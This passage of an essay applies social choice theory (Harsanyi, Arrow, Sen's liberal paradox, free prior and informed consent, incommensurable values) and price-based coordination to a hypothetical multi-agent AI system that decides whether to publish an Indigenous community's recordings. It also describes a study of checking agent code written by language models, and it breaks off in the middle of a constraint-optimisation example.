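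In one of several defences of Harsanyi, Fleurbaey and Mongin start with an observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare. They assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that the welfare numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that anyone else who satisfies the conditions maximises a weighted sum of the same numbers. This closes most of the gap that Sen identified, but it doesn't determine the weights.

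Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, doubts that there was a gap. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. If so, Harsanyi proposed a way to make a vague word exact, rather than confusing utility with some other well-defined thing. He then showed that welfare in this sense adds up.

For people's well-being, I'd-say-so verdicts aside, Greaves's reply is a serious one.

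The theorem helps the archive less because the archive's scores are already based on counts of recordings and hours. To use the theorem, the archive would have to set those counts aside and derive new scores from each agent's choices between gambles.

### When the agents expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato consider two individuals who have different utilities but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options. If they and society each maximise expected utility by their own probability estimates, and society follows the Pareto principle, the two individuals' estimates must be identical. Agents with different data and objectives will rarely have identical estimates.

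*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example of the conflict. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. They could split the cake and get 20 each, or agree that Alice gets all of it if it looks red and Bob gets all of it if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, so both prefer it to the split, even though the bet produces a total of only 30 whatever the colour and the split produces 40.

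No fixed weights make the robot honour the bet. If Alice's weight is between a third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Above two thirds, it always gives her the whole cake, and below a third, it always gives Bob the whole cake. At exactly a third or two thirds, two divisions have the same total, but one owner still expects less than 27.

Critch proves that a policy which no other policy dominates, by the owners' own expectations, has to change the weights as evidence comes in. It multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the robot has observed:

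new weight ∝ old weight × probability the owner gave to the observations

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27, splitting it is worth 20, and giving Bob the whole cake is worth 3. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the result and shows that the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem, when the owners have the same beliefs.

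The rule has strange effects in the archive example. Suppose the cultural sensitivity agent expects D's classifier to be wrong about one in five of the songs it clears, and the other three agents expect it to be wrong about one in a hundred. If the community checks one cleared song and finds that it should have stayed closed, cultural sensitivity counts twenty times as much as before, relative to the other objectives, and B wins easily. If the community instead checks two songs and finds both properly cleared, the weight of cultural sensitivity falls to about 0.65. With the scores otherwise unchanged, A then beats D by 25 to 24.6, and the archive would publish everything because the cultural sensitivity agent had been a little too pessimistic about the classifier.

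Alice and Bob have a reason to accept such shifts, since each agreed to the bet in advance. The archive owns all four agents, so it has no other party to bet with. It would do better to give the agents the same forecast of the classifier's errors, so that the weights could stay fixed.

Averaging the agents' forecasts is an unsafe way to get a shared one. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people initially give three possibilities chances of 49, 2 and 49 per cent. Suppose the two are agents and the possibilities are explanations for a corrupted audio file. One agent finds evidence that rules out the third explanation, and the other finds evidence that rules out the first. Each now gives the second explanation about a 4 per cent chance, and so does their average, although their combined evidence proves it by ruling out the other two. The agents need to share their evidence as well as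 their conclusions.

### Compromises that no weights can reach

Even with shared forecasts and agreed weights, a sum can miss options that an archive might want. Suppose there are two objectives and three options, with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the compromise, (4, 4), never wins, whatever weights an engineer tries.

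A reasonable reply is Critch's result that if a system can choose between policies at random, every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives expected scores of (5, 5), which dominate (4, 4). With 400 recordings, the archive may not need to randomise, because it could treat half of them one way and half the other.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the scores measure. Averaging over many decisions is reasonable for storage budgets. But full respect for half of a community's ceremonial songs and none for the other half does not amount to moderate respect, and the community would probably prefer the score of 4.

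Each of the four options in the archive's table wins under some set of weights, so the problem doesn't arise there. It could arise if someone proposed a more modest compromise.

### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

If points are so hard to compare, the archive could ask its agents only to rank the options. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this leads to a different difficulty. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of agents, at least two, and a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent overall ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

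- If every agent ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- No agent is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent overall ranking. If three agents rank options X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one.

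The archive's rankings don't produce a cycle, but they leave A and D tied. The two rank equally on preservation and efficiency, while A ranks higher on access and D ranks higher on cultural sensitivity. The scores break the tie because they include the size of each gain and loss, which rankings leave out.

Arrow's theorem does not rule out adding comparable scores, because a sum uses more information than rankings. The sum always gives a consistent order, respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and compares A with D using only their own scores. But the scores must be comparable. Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if each agent has its own numerical scale and nobody can say how the agents' units compare. Stretching every objective from 0 to 1 avoids any judgement about units, but it makes the comparison between A and D depend on the scores of other options. This is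 why a vault that nobody wanted could determine whether A or D ranked higher.

### Two other rules

Instead of adding comparable scores, the archive could multiply them or choose the option whose lowest score is highest.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 25 | 24 | 23 | 26 |
| Product | 0 | 540 | 0 | 1,512 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

D wins under all three. The product and the lowest score also select the (4, 4) compromise, which no weighted sum can select, because both are zero for any option that scores zero on either objective.

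The product comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Each party measures its gain from the outcome it would get if talks failed, and the solution is the deal with the largest product of gains. Changing the scale of one party's scores doesn't change which deal wins. If the access agent scores out of 20, every product doubles and D still wins, so the rule avoids the problem shown in the first table.

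The product depends instead on where each scale starts. Adding 10 points to every cultural sensitivity score would not change the order of the sums, but it would give A a product of 5,400 and D only 5,292. Multiplying the raw scores assumes that each agent would get 0 without an agreement. But if talks failed and the recordings stayed unpublished, the cultural sensitivity agent might well score that outcome at 8, because nothing sacred would have gone online. D, which it scores at 4, would then be worse for it than no agreement, and Nash's theory would rule D out. Critch lists the same difficulty among the open problems for jointly owned AI systems, since an undominated policy can still leave one party worse off than it would be with no deal.

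Economists associate the rule of choosing the option with the highest lowest score with the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted institutions to favour the worst-off. The rule assumes that score levels are comparable across objectives, so that a 4 for cultural sensitivity is a worse result than a 6 for efficiency. If the cultural sensitivity agent scored out of 4 instead of 10, D's lowest score would be 1.6 and B would win with 2. The rule also depends only on each option's lowest score. An option with 5 on every objective would beat D, even though it gains one point on cultural sensitivity and loses four on preservation, two on access and one on efficiency.

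Three rules with different assumptions agree on D, which is mildly reassuring, but they agree only because D has 4 points for cultural sensitivity, the score that is hardest to defend. If the archive lowered that score to 1 because of a few wrongly published ceremonial songs, D would have a total of 23, a product of 378 and a lowest score of 1. The sum would then favour A, which publishes everything, while the other two rules would favour B, which asks the community first.

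### Learning with several objectives

Researchers face the same choices when they train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. *Multi-Objective Quantile-Based Reinforcement Learning for Modern Urban Planning* (Pelcner, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents decide which land to turn into housing. Some agents represent policymakers, and others represent investors who act on local information. Each agent computes its own reward. The simulation then weights these rewards, adds them to a reward for the public benefit of keeping forests and farmland, and gives every agent the same total, which encourages agents with different objectives to cooperate.

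The researchers choose the weights. They define four scenarios that weigh three preferences differently: building far from bogs, mountains and heath; losing little woodland and farmland; and building close to existing towns. This is sensible when nobody can derive the weights, because planners can see how the plan depends on them, but someone still has to choose among the scenarios.

Others would avoid a single total. In a 2026 workshop keynote, Roxana Rădulescu argues that ordinary reinforcement learning often falls short on problems such as tax policy and traffic because it reduces complex trade-offs to one number (in Yazdanpanah, Ajmeri and colleagues, *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2026*, 2026). She favours multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps the objectives separate and lets people and agents work out solutions together.

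A single number can also hide the reasons for a decision. Baldoni and colleagues, in the same proceedings, describe a shared-ride service that fails to find a vehicle for a passenger in time. The agent that assigns vehicles can truthfully report that none was available. But the passenger may have needed an accessible vehicle, another agent may have given priority to vulnerable users, and traffic may have blocked a route. Nobody can tell which of these to fix without information from several agents. An archive that recorded only D's 26 points would similarly struggle to explain to the community why its songs were online.

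Some multi-objective methods therefore return a set of policies instead of one. Critch and Russell cite an algorithm from 1998 that learns a set of undominated policies, and a later one that approximates the best policies for every possible weighting. The later algorithm would miss a compromise like (4, 4) unless the system could mix policies at random. Either way, someone still has to make the final choice. Given the archive's table, the software would return all four options.

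## Refusal as a constraint instead of a score

A simple way to shorten that list is to exclude some options before adding up the scores. If the archive requires a cultural sensitivity score of at least 8, only B remains. This lowers the best available total by 2 points, from D's 26 to B's 24.

Moving from D to B loses 4 points of access and 4 of efficiency and gains 6 of cultural sensitivity, a net loss of 2 points. Like the totals, this loss depends on the scales. It would be 8 points if the access agent scored out of 20, and there would be no loss if cultural sensitivity counted double, because B would then have the highest total. The exact minimum matters less. Lowering it from 8 to 5 would not change the result, but lowering it to 4 would make D the choice again and recover the 2 points.

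A utilitarian sees the two points as a loss. The public will hear fewer songs, the archive will spend more, and the total already includes the six points that the community gains. On this view, adding a constraint means counting the community's interest twice. If six points seem too few, the archive should correct the score or the weight.

Someone who defends the community's rights can accept the arithmetic and still deny that anyone has lost something they were entitled to. A law against burglary leaves burglars worse off, but few people would count the burglars' lost gains against the law. If the archive never had the right to publish the songs, the same applies to the access that D would have created. A utilitarian does count the burglar's loss, and supports the law because victims lose more. The two disagree about whether some gains should count at all, and a more accurate score for D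 would not settle that.

### Four kinds of protection

An archivist who wants cultural sensitivity to "come first" could mean several things. She might want to give it a large weight, so that each point of cultural sensitivity counts for many points of anything else. She might want to set a minimum score for it and compare the options that reach that minimum by their totals. She might want strict priority, where the archive compares options on cultural sensitivity alone and uses the other scores only to break ties. Or she might think the community has a right to decide, in which case its answer stands whatever the scores are.

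These lead to different choices when the scores for everything else grow. Under an invented option E, the community decides once for each type of song instead of once for each recording. E is slightly less respectful than B but uses slightly fewer resources. It has 8 points for cultural sensitivity and 15 for everything else, compared with 10 and 14 for B and 4 and 22 for D. Suppose a donor then offers money for putting songs online quickly. A donation of size 20 adds 20 points to D's other scores, 10 to E's and none to B's, and the scores can now go above 10.

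| Rule | No donation | Donation of 20 | Donation of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural sensitivity counts ten times | B | B | D |
| Cultural sensitivity of at least 8, then the highest total | B | E | E |
| Cultural sensitivity first, other scores only for ties | B | B | B |
| The community decides | Its choice | Its choice | Its choice |

A large enough donation can outweigh any fixed weight. The threshold excludes D regardless of the donation, but it still lets a donation offset the two-point difference between B and E. Strict priority doesn't allow that trade either.

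The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains two of these patterns, which the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping" and "discontinuity." Trumping means that any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another, and discontinuity means that enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. Both are compatible with exact measurement, so a program can handle them, even by adding up scores. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the other three objectives can differ by at most 30 points in total between two options, so a weight of 31 on cultural sensitivity works exactly like strict priority. An engineer could imitate the threshold by deducting a thousand points from any option below 8. The program would then choose correctly, although the deduction would not measure anything.

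The community's right to decide is harder to imitate, because the table doesn't show what the community would decide. It might accept D if the donor also paid for language classes, or it might refuse E. Whether it is right to put the same songs online depends on whether the community has agreed. The archive could add a score for whether the community had decided, but if that score had an ordinary weight, a large enough donation would outweigh it too.

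### Free, prior and informed consent

The best-known right of this kind is free, prior and informed consent, a standard in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Consent is free if nobody has coerced or manipulated the people who give it. It is prior if they give it before the decision and have had enough time to deliberate in their own way. It is informed if they know what will happen and what could go wrong. They must also be able to say no. The declaration asks states to provide redress for cultural, religious and spiritual property taken without such consent.

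The Passamaquoddy could not have given prior consent to the opening of the funeral ceremony, because they learned of the recordings only years later. Under B, the same right also lets the community publish every song, so an agent that blocked publication to protect the community would violate that right.

The strength of this right is disputed. Under the declaration, states must consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent for laws and for projects on Indigenous land. Some governments read this as a duty to seek consent, while many Indigenous advocates read it as a duty to get consent before going ahead. If the archive only had to seek consent, it could consult the community and publish despite a refusal, so consent would be closer to a heavily weighted factor than to a right to decide. The CARE principle of "authority to control" suggests the stronger reading.

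A community with this right has authority over its own recordings but cannot stop the archive's other decisions or inspect its budget, so it is not a central reviewer. The archive could therefore make its program wait for the community's answer and still have no central review, though it would be giving up the premise that a sum of scores can express every objective's standing. Somebody would have to make sure the agents waited, since teams of AI agents sometimes lose track of constraints.

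### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights to decide can conflict with a principle that almost everyone accepts. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) used the example of a prudish man, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel known for its sex scenes. Either the prude reads the book (P), the lewd man reads it (L), or nobody does (N).

The prude would like nobody to read it. If someone must, he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it, so his order is N, P, L. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would like it even more if the prude had to, so his order is P, L, N. Suppose each man may decide what he reads.

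1. The choice between N and P concerns only the prude's reading, and he prefers N. So N is better than P.
2. The choice between L and N concerns only the lewd man's reading, and he prefers L. So L is better than N.
3. Both men prefer P to L. So P is better than L.

N beats P, P beats L, and L beats N. Whatever happens, something else was better.

Four assumptions cannot all hold together. The rule must work for any preferences people may have (unrestricted domain). Society follows the Pareto principle, so it prefers whatever everyone prefers. At least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, which Sen calls minimal liberalism. And society's ranking must always leave a best option. Geist (2009), in a lecture also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, goes through the proof for every case. If the two people's pairs share one option, as here, the cycle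 has three steps. If they share none, unanimous preferences can link the pairs at both ends, and the cycle has four steps.

The same thing can happen to the archive. Suppose two neighbouring communities sang together on one recording, and each may decide whether the song appears on its own website. The northern community wants it on neither site (N), but would rather publish it with a proper explanation (P) than leave that to the southern community (L). The southern community wants the song published, ideally on the northern site, because the northern elders know it best. The northern order is N, P, L and the southern order is P, L, N. These are the same orders as with the book, although neither community has prudish or voyeuristic motives.

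With only one community, its veto can't conflict with unanimity if unanimity includes that community, since it can't veto something it prefers. But the archive's program checks for unanimity among its four agents. Suppose all four score publishing a lullaby above closing it, including the cultural sensitivity agent, which has no record of a restriction. The community refuses because the singer's family is in mourning. The veto of a single right-holder then conflicts with the agents' unanimous preference, and any sum of their scores with positive weights will publish the lullaby.

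The economist Julian Blau showed in 1975 that Sen's conflict arises only when people have preferences about each other's private affairs. The archive's agents are meddlesome in this way by design, because the access agent's job is to score what happens to other people's songs. Geist thinks it would be hard to justify ruling out some human preferences to escape the paradox, but an archive can change how its agents are designed. It can instruct its access agent to give no score to recordings that a community has reserved, and then the agents have no unanimous preference about them to override the community's choice. The two communities would still have their own preferences, which the archive has no right to change.

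Comparable scores offer a way around Arrow's theorem, but Sen argues in his Nobel lecture (1999) that they cannot satisfactorily resolve the liberal paradox. The prude has a claim to decide what he reads because it is his own reading, whether or not he dislikes the book more than the lewd man would enjoy his discomfort. Sen distinguishes the opportunity aspect of liberty, which is getting what one would have chosen in one's own sphere, from the process aspect, which is being in charge of the choice. A perfect prediction by the cultural sensitivity agent would give the community what it would have chosen, but would not put it in charge of the choice.

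Sen proposes resolving the conflict by letting each principle limit the other, with priorities that take account of the trade-offs people would endorse. This is sensible, but it requires asking people about those trade-offs, because a table of scores does not contain that information.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people may waive their rights. Geist explains that if both men insist on their rights, the lewd man reads the book. If the prude waives his, he ends up reading it himself, which he prefers to the lewd man reading it. A community could likewise license some songs in return for money or copies of other recordings, so a right to decide need not block a deal that benefits everyone. But only the community may waive that right, and its consent may not be free if it badly needs the money.

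More recently, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that rights and the Pareto principle can conflict even when people describe the same thing differently. The prude and the lewd man agree on what reading a book is, but an archive may describe as a sound file what a community describes as part of a ceremony. According to Mapping Ignorance, a science website, some had hoped that allowing for such differences would soften the paradox.

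### Values that may have no common scale

Rights aside, there may be no correct number of points for access that equals one point for cultural sensitivity. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better, but it doesn't seem to. So neither career is better than the other, and they aren't equal either.

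Suppose an archivist thinks neither B nor D is better, and then D becomes a little cheaper. If she still does not think D is better, no sum of scores can represent her view. A sum would have to give B and D equal totals at first, and the lower price would then put D ahead.

Raz also considered a person who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. He argued that people are indignant at the offer partly because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He did not claim that companionship is worth more than money. Someone who takes the money isn't being irrational, but has chosen a life without that sort of companionship. By analogy, an archive that trades funeral songs against storage costs may be well run, but it cannot be a custodian that a community would trust with those songs.

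The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a problem for a general theory of value, but it is less of one for an archive that has accepted a community's recordings on the community's terms.

Chang thinks that very different things can still be comparable. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their work was too different for them to be exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang finds it implausible that one small difference in creativity could make two artists incomparable. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, and calls them "on a par".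 *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes parity from incomparability and from indeterminacy, where it is unsettled which relation holds.

Other philosophers hold that two options can only be better, worse or equal. John Broome argues that the puzzling cases are vague, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Others think that we don't know enough about the options, or that the meaning of comparative words guarantees an answer. Some evidence suggests that people can compare more than they think they can. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* cites research by Beattie in which people found it hard to weigh a higher risk of cancer against a lower risk of osteoporosis, but their judgements were often consistent and reliable.

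If Raz or Chang is right, the archive cannot settle the choice between B and D by picking the largest total, but that does not make B the right choice. If the two are on a par, the archive may choose either, so incommensurability alone does not give the community a veto. Someone still has to choose, though, and the people whose songs they are have a good claim to do so.

A program that picked freely among such options could also make a series of permissible swaps that left the archive with something plainly worse than it started with. It might swap B for a slightly worse version of D, and later swap that for a slightly worse version of B. Broome answers that someone who has chosen one career over another has also rejected every worse version of the other, unless they disown the first decision. The program would need a record of its past choices and some reason to stick to them.

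### Values that people refuse to trade

Psychologists have studied how people respond when asked to make such comparisons. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely significant, which rules out trading it for anything ordinary. They summarize this attitude as "To compare is to destroy."

Their first experiment asked political activists, from libertarians to Marxists, about routine transactions, such as paying for a house or a gardener, and about buying things that Americans could not legally buy, such as body organs and babies. The second experiment compared these taboo trade-offs with tragic ones, which set one sacred value against another. In the taboo version, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a small boy's liver transplant or spend the money on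 the hospital's other needs. In the tragic version, he had to choose between two sick children.

People responded to the taboo trade-offs with outrage and with what the researchers call moral cleansing, which means acts that reaffirm the threatened value. They judged the administrator more harshly if he thought for a long time before saving the boy than if he saved him at once, but when he had to choose between two children, they judged him more favourably for thinking longer. The archive's table puts ceremonial songs next to storage costs and has a program weigh them against each other, so a community might object to the comparison even if B won.

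Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, explain such refusals as rules about actions. They used questionnaires to ask people whether actions such as destroying natural forests would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or unacceptable however great the benefits were. People who chose the second answer tended to show other signs of following a rule. They often thought that the amount of damage made no difference to how wrong the action was, felt a special responsibility for what they did themselves, and became angry at the thought of the action. Baron and Spranca point out that these rules create difficulties for government agencies, which usually try to optimise.

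Later studies found people more flexible. Baron and Leshner challenged people who had called a value absolute, for example by asking them to think of counterexamples, and many then accepted some trade-offs. Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

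The wording of a question can also change how much people care about numbers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making* describes a scenario in which diverting a food convoy would save 1,000 people but leave 100 others to die. Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin found that people with protected values paid less attention to such numbers than others did when questioned one way, and more when questioned another way. But in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found that describing outcomes as gains or losses in choices about the environment swayed people with few protected values but not people with strong ones. Their protected values tended to involve duties to act rather than prohibitions.

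The experiments give a reason to doubt that a stated refusal always amounts to an infinite value. But an archive should not conclude from them that a community will give way if asked repeatedly. Most were surveys of individuals answering hypothetical questions, while a community deciding about a funeral song has its own procedures and has to live with the result. Even if persistence did work, consent obtained by wearing people down would hardly be free.

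### What utilitarians can say in reply

A utilitarian can support a firm rule of consent because of its results. Suppose publishing under D gains 2 points over B, but one time in four the community finds a song online that it would have closed and withdraws from later projects worth 10 points. The expected loss is 2.5 points, so the archive does better to ask. Scores are also unreliable. D's lead disappears if its cultural sensitivity score is more than two points too high, and an archive that follows a rule does not have to get that number right.

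The same move lets a utilitarian in the tradition of John Stuart Mill answer Sen. Society applies the Pareto principle when choosing a system of rights, and it chooses the system that makes people's lives go best. Once those rights are set, the prude may put the book down even if both men would prefer that he read it.

If a rule is justified by its results, it seems that it should give way whenever breaking it would have better results. In 1956 the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called keeping the rule in such a case superstitious "rule-worship". The community would then lose its protection whenever a rich donor wanted the songs badly enough. A defender of the rule can reply that archivists who may make exceptions for large donations will make too many, so a rule without exceptions works better. If so, the utilitarian and the defender of rights will agree about nearly every case, but they will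 still disagree about whether breaking the rule would wrong the community when it did no harm.

Uncertainty is a more serious problem for absolute priorities. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that a person with a protected value acts as if that value had infinite utility, and they doubt that the idea is coherent. Any chance of an infinite loss, however small, outweighs every finite gain. An archive that treated leaks as infinite losses would never digitise a ceremonial song, because a digital copy might leak, and it would spend all its money to reduce the chance of a leak from one in a million to one in two million.

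The archive could instead tolerate small risks, say anything below 1 per cent. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith objected to this approach in 2006. If each of 400 songs has a 0.9 per cent chance of being one that should have stayed closed, each passes the test. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 400 is wrong is 1 − 0.991⁴⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent, so the archive would almost certainly do what the rule forbids even though it followed the rule for every song.

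Applying the limit to the whole collection would fix this example, but the archive would then have to decide what counts as one collection and whether next year's recordings belong to it. A better answer is to give the community the right to decide what risk to accept, once the archive has told it how often the classifier makes mistakes and how copies might leak. The community may accept a lot of risk for some songs and none for others, and nobody has to assign any song infinite value.

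Rights can also conflict. Suppose one of the two communities on the joint recording wants it public as evidence in a land claim, and the other wants it closed because it names the dead. If both have an absolute right to decide, no option is permissible. Infinite scores would not resolve the conflict either. As Baron and Leshner point out, one person with an infinite value makes any average infinite, and with infinite values on both sides there is no total to compare.

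The archive could keep the recording closed until both communities agree to publish it. This has some merit, because the archive can open a closed recording later but can't recall a published one. Still, the default favours one side, and if the land claim comes to court next month, waiting may decide the case. The utilitarian will say that someone now has to weigh the two claims, and that is probably right. But the archive, or whoever settles the dispute, can weigh a land claim against the names of the dead without including download counts and storage costs.

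## Reaching the best total without a central planner

If all four options in the archive's table are permissible and the agents report their scores honestly, they can easily find the largest sum without a coordinator. Each agent sends its column of four scores to the other three. Every agent then adds up the scores for each option and finds that D has the highest total, with 26 points.

An archive that decides about each recording separately has a much harder problem. With 400 recordings, each open or closed, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, a 121-digit number. The recordings share limited storage and staff time, and opening one may reveal what another was closed to protect. The agents therefore can't settle them one at a time with 400 small sums, as they could if the recordings were independent. They have to search for a good combination while each knows only part of the problem.

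### Sharing storage by price

Suppose three of the agents share 100 terabytes of storage. Having x terabytes is worth 5 ln x points to the preservation agent, 3 ln x to the access agent and 2 ln x to the cultural sensitivity agent, which needs space for the community's own versions and notes. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as x grows, so each extra terabyte is worth less than the one before. The efficiency agent gets no storage, and its concern, cost, is represented by a price per terabyte, measured in the same points.

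A short program announces a price p, and each agent replies with the amount it would take. To an agent whose value is a ln x, an extra terabyte is worth about a ÷ x points. The agent asks for storage until that equals the price, which gives x = a ÷ p. The program then changes the price:

new price = old price + 0.001 × (total demand − 100)

| Round | Price | Preservation | Access | Cultural sensitivity | Total demand |
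|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 0.117 | 42.9 | 25.7 | 17.1 | 85.7 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 48.8 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 97.7 |
| Settled | 0.100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

At the final price, one more terabyte is worth the same 0.1 points to every agent (5 ÷ 50, 3 ÷ 30 and 2 ÷ 20). Moving storage from one agent to another would therefore lose more points than it gained, so no other division has a higher total. The agents get about 35.8 points in total, compared with 35.1 if they had split the storage equally.

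No agent needed to see another agent's function. The preservation agent used its own function and the price, and the program used only the sum of the requests. The Stanford engineer Boyd teaches the general version of this method, dual decomposition, in which a master algorithm adjusts prices instead of allocating the resource directly. The master algorithm is central because every agent deals with it, but it has no data on what storage is worth to any of them. An agent's requests can still reveal its function. Anyone who knew that the preservation agent's value had the form a ln x could find a by multiplying its first request by the price, since 25 × 0.2 = 5.

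The method works here because storage is divisible and has diminishing returns. As the price falls, total demand rises smoothly, so at some price it is exactly 100. Smaller price adjustments are more likely to settle at that price but take longer to reach it. If the program multiplied excess demand by 0.003 instead of 0.001, the price would go from 0.2 to 0.05, then to 0.35, 0.14 and 0.06, and it would never settle.

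### Errors in the agents' own models

Coordination by price maximizes the total of whatever functions the agents actually use, even if those functions are wrong. If a programmer had written 2 ln x for preservation by mistake, the price would have settled just as smoothly, at 0.07, which would not have looked wrong, and preservation would have got 29 terabytes instead of 50.

Such mistakes become more likely when a language model writes the agents from a description in ordinary English. Xu, Wang and Dinh (2026), in *OptiLoop*, a study from Amazon, looked for them by watching how a new agent behaves while it coordinates. Their agents have to agree on one shared plan, such as how many units a retailer will order from a supplier. Each round has three steps:

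1. Each agent proposes the plan that suits it best, given its own current price and a penalty for straying from the joint plan.
2. A coordinator averages the proposals into a new joint plan.
3. The coordinator adjusts each agent's price according to how far its proposal was from the average.

The process stops when the proposals agree and the joint plan no longer moves.

In the tests, the new agent represented the supplier, and the researchers wrote a trusted agent for the retailer by hand. After the two coordinated in a short trial run, eleven checks tested for problems, such as an order that moved the wrong way when the price rose, or a cost that appeared in the data but not in the code. Based on the results, a language model accepted the agent, patched its code or rewrote the underlying mathematics. Xu and colleagues wrote 80 supply-chain scenarios, used 40 to collect lessons from past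 mistakes, and tested on each of the other 40 five times.

| Version | Supplier's objective correct | Joint plan as good as the best |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 45% | 48% |
| Checks on the agent alone | 66% | 68.5% |
| Checks during coordination added | 80% | 80% |
| Lessons from past mistakes added | 93% | 89% |

"Correct" means within 0.1 per cent of a version that the researchers wrote by hand, and the best joint plan is the one that a single central calculation finds. After ordinary checks, a third of the agents were still wrong. The checks during coordination fixed a good share of these, but some of those checks only read the code, so not all of the improvement came from coordination. Of 13 scenarios that the ordinary checks left wrong, the code checks alone fixed four, the behaviour checks alone fixed five, and both together fixed eight.

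Checking an agent's behaviour can reveal mistakes that checking its code misses. In one case, a supplier's two warehouses each received 25 units of every product a week, and each unit cost money to make. The language model mistakenly treated making and receiving units as separate sources of supply, so the agent set production to zero and filled its orders from the weekly deliveries, avoiding the production cost. The program ran, its plans were feasible, and each line looked reasonable. But when the researchers' system raised the target order from 30 to 80 units, the agent reported that it was better off, even though a supplier's costs should rise with every unit. The repaired agent's objective was still off by 90 per cent when the system used only the code checks, but the error disappeared when it used only the behaviour checks.

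Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, wrote these agents, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But some of the remaining mistakes arose because descriptions had several reasonable readings, and a trial run can't determine which one the business meant. The tests also had a trusted counterpart and a correct answer to compare with. An archive could write a trusted model of its storage costs, but it has nothing comparable for the value of keeping a funeral song closed. All 80 scenarios involved divisible quantities and no increasing returns, which are the conditions under which coordination by price works best.

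### Choices that nobody can split

Because a recording is either open or closed, there may be no price that leads to the best plan. Suppose the archive has 100 hours of staff time for preparing recordings. A long recording takes 60 hours and is worth 9 points, while two shorter ones each take 50 hours and are worth 6 points. The best plan is to publish the two shorter ones, for 12 points.

No hourly price leads to that plan. Above 0.15 points an hour, none of the recordings is worth preparing. Between 0.12 and 0.15, only the long one is worth preparing, and it earns 9 points and leaves 40 hours unused. Below 0.12, all three are worth preparing, and they need 160 hours. The program would lower the price whenever hours were left over and raise it whenever they ran short, so the price would keep moving above and below 0.12.

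The price still gives an upper limit on how many points the archive could be missing. At 0.12 points per hour, the 100 hours are worth 12 points, and the long recording earns 1.8 points more than the hours it uses are worth. No plan can be worth more than their sum, 13.8 points, so an archive that settled for the 9-point plan would know it was giving up at most 4.8 points.

Distributed constraint optimisation is a more general method for choices like these. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2016) surveys the field. A problem consists of agents, the choices each agent controls, the options for each choice, and functions that each score a combination of a few choices. The aim is to find the options that give the best total score. A function can also forbid a combination, so a community's refusal can be included as a constraint. Each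 agent normally knows only the functions that involve its own choices.

In *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*, Petcu and Faltings introduced DPOP, a message-passing algorithm that always finds the best total. In a small example, the preservation agent chooses the quality of the listening copies, the access agent chooses where people hear them, and the cultural sensitivity agent chooses who checks them first. Each number below is the combined score of the two agents involved.

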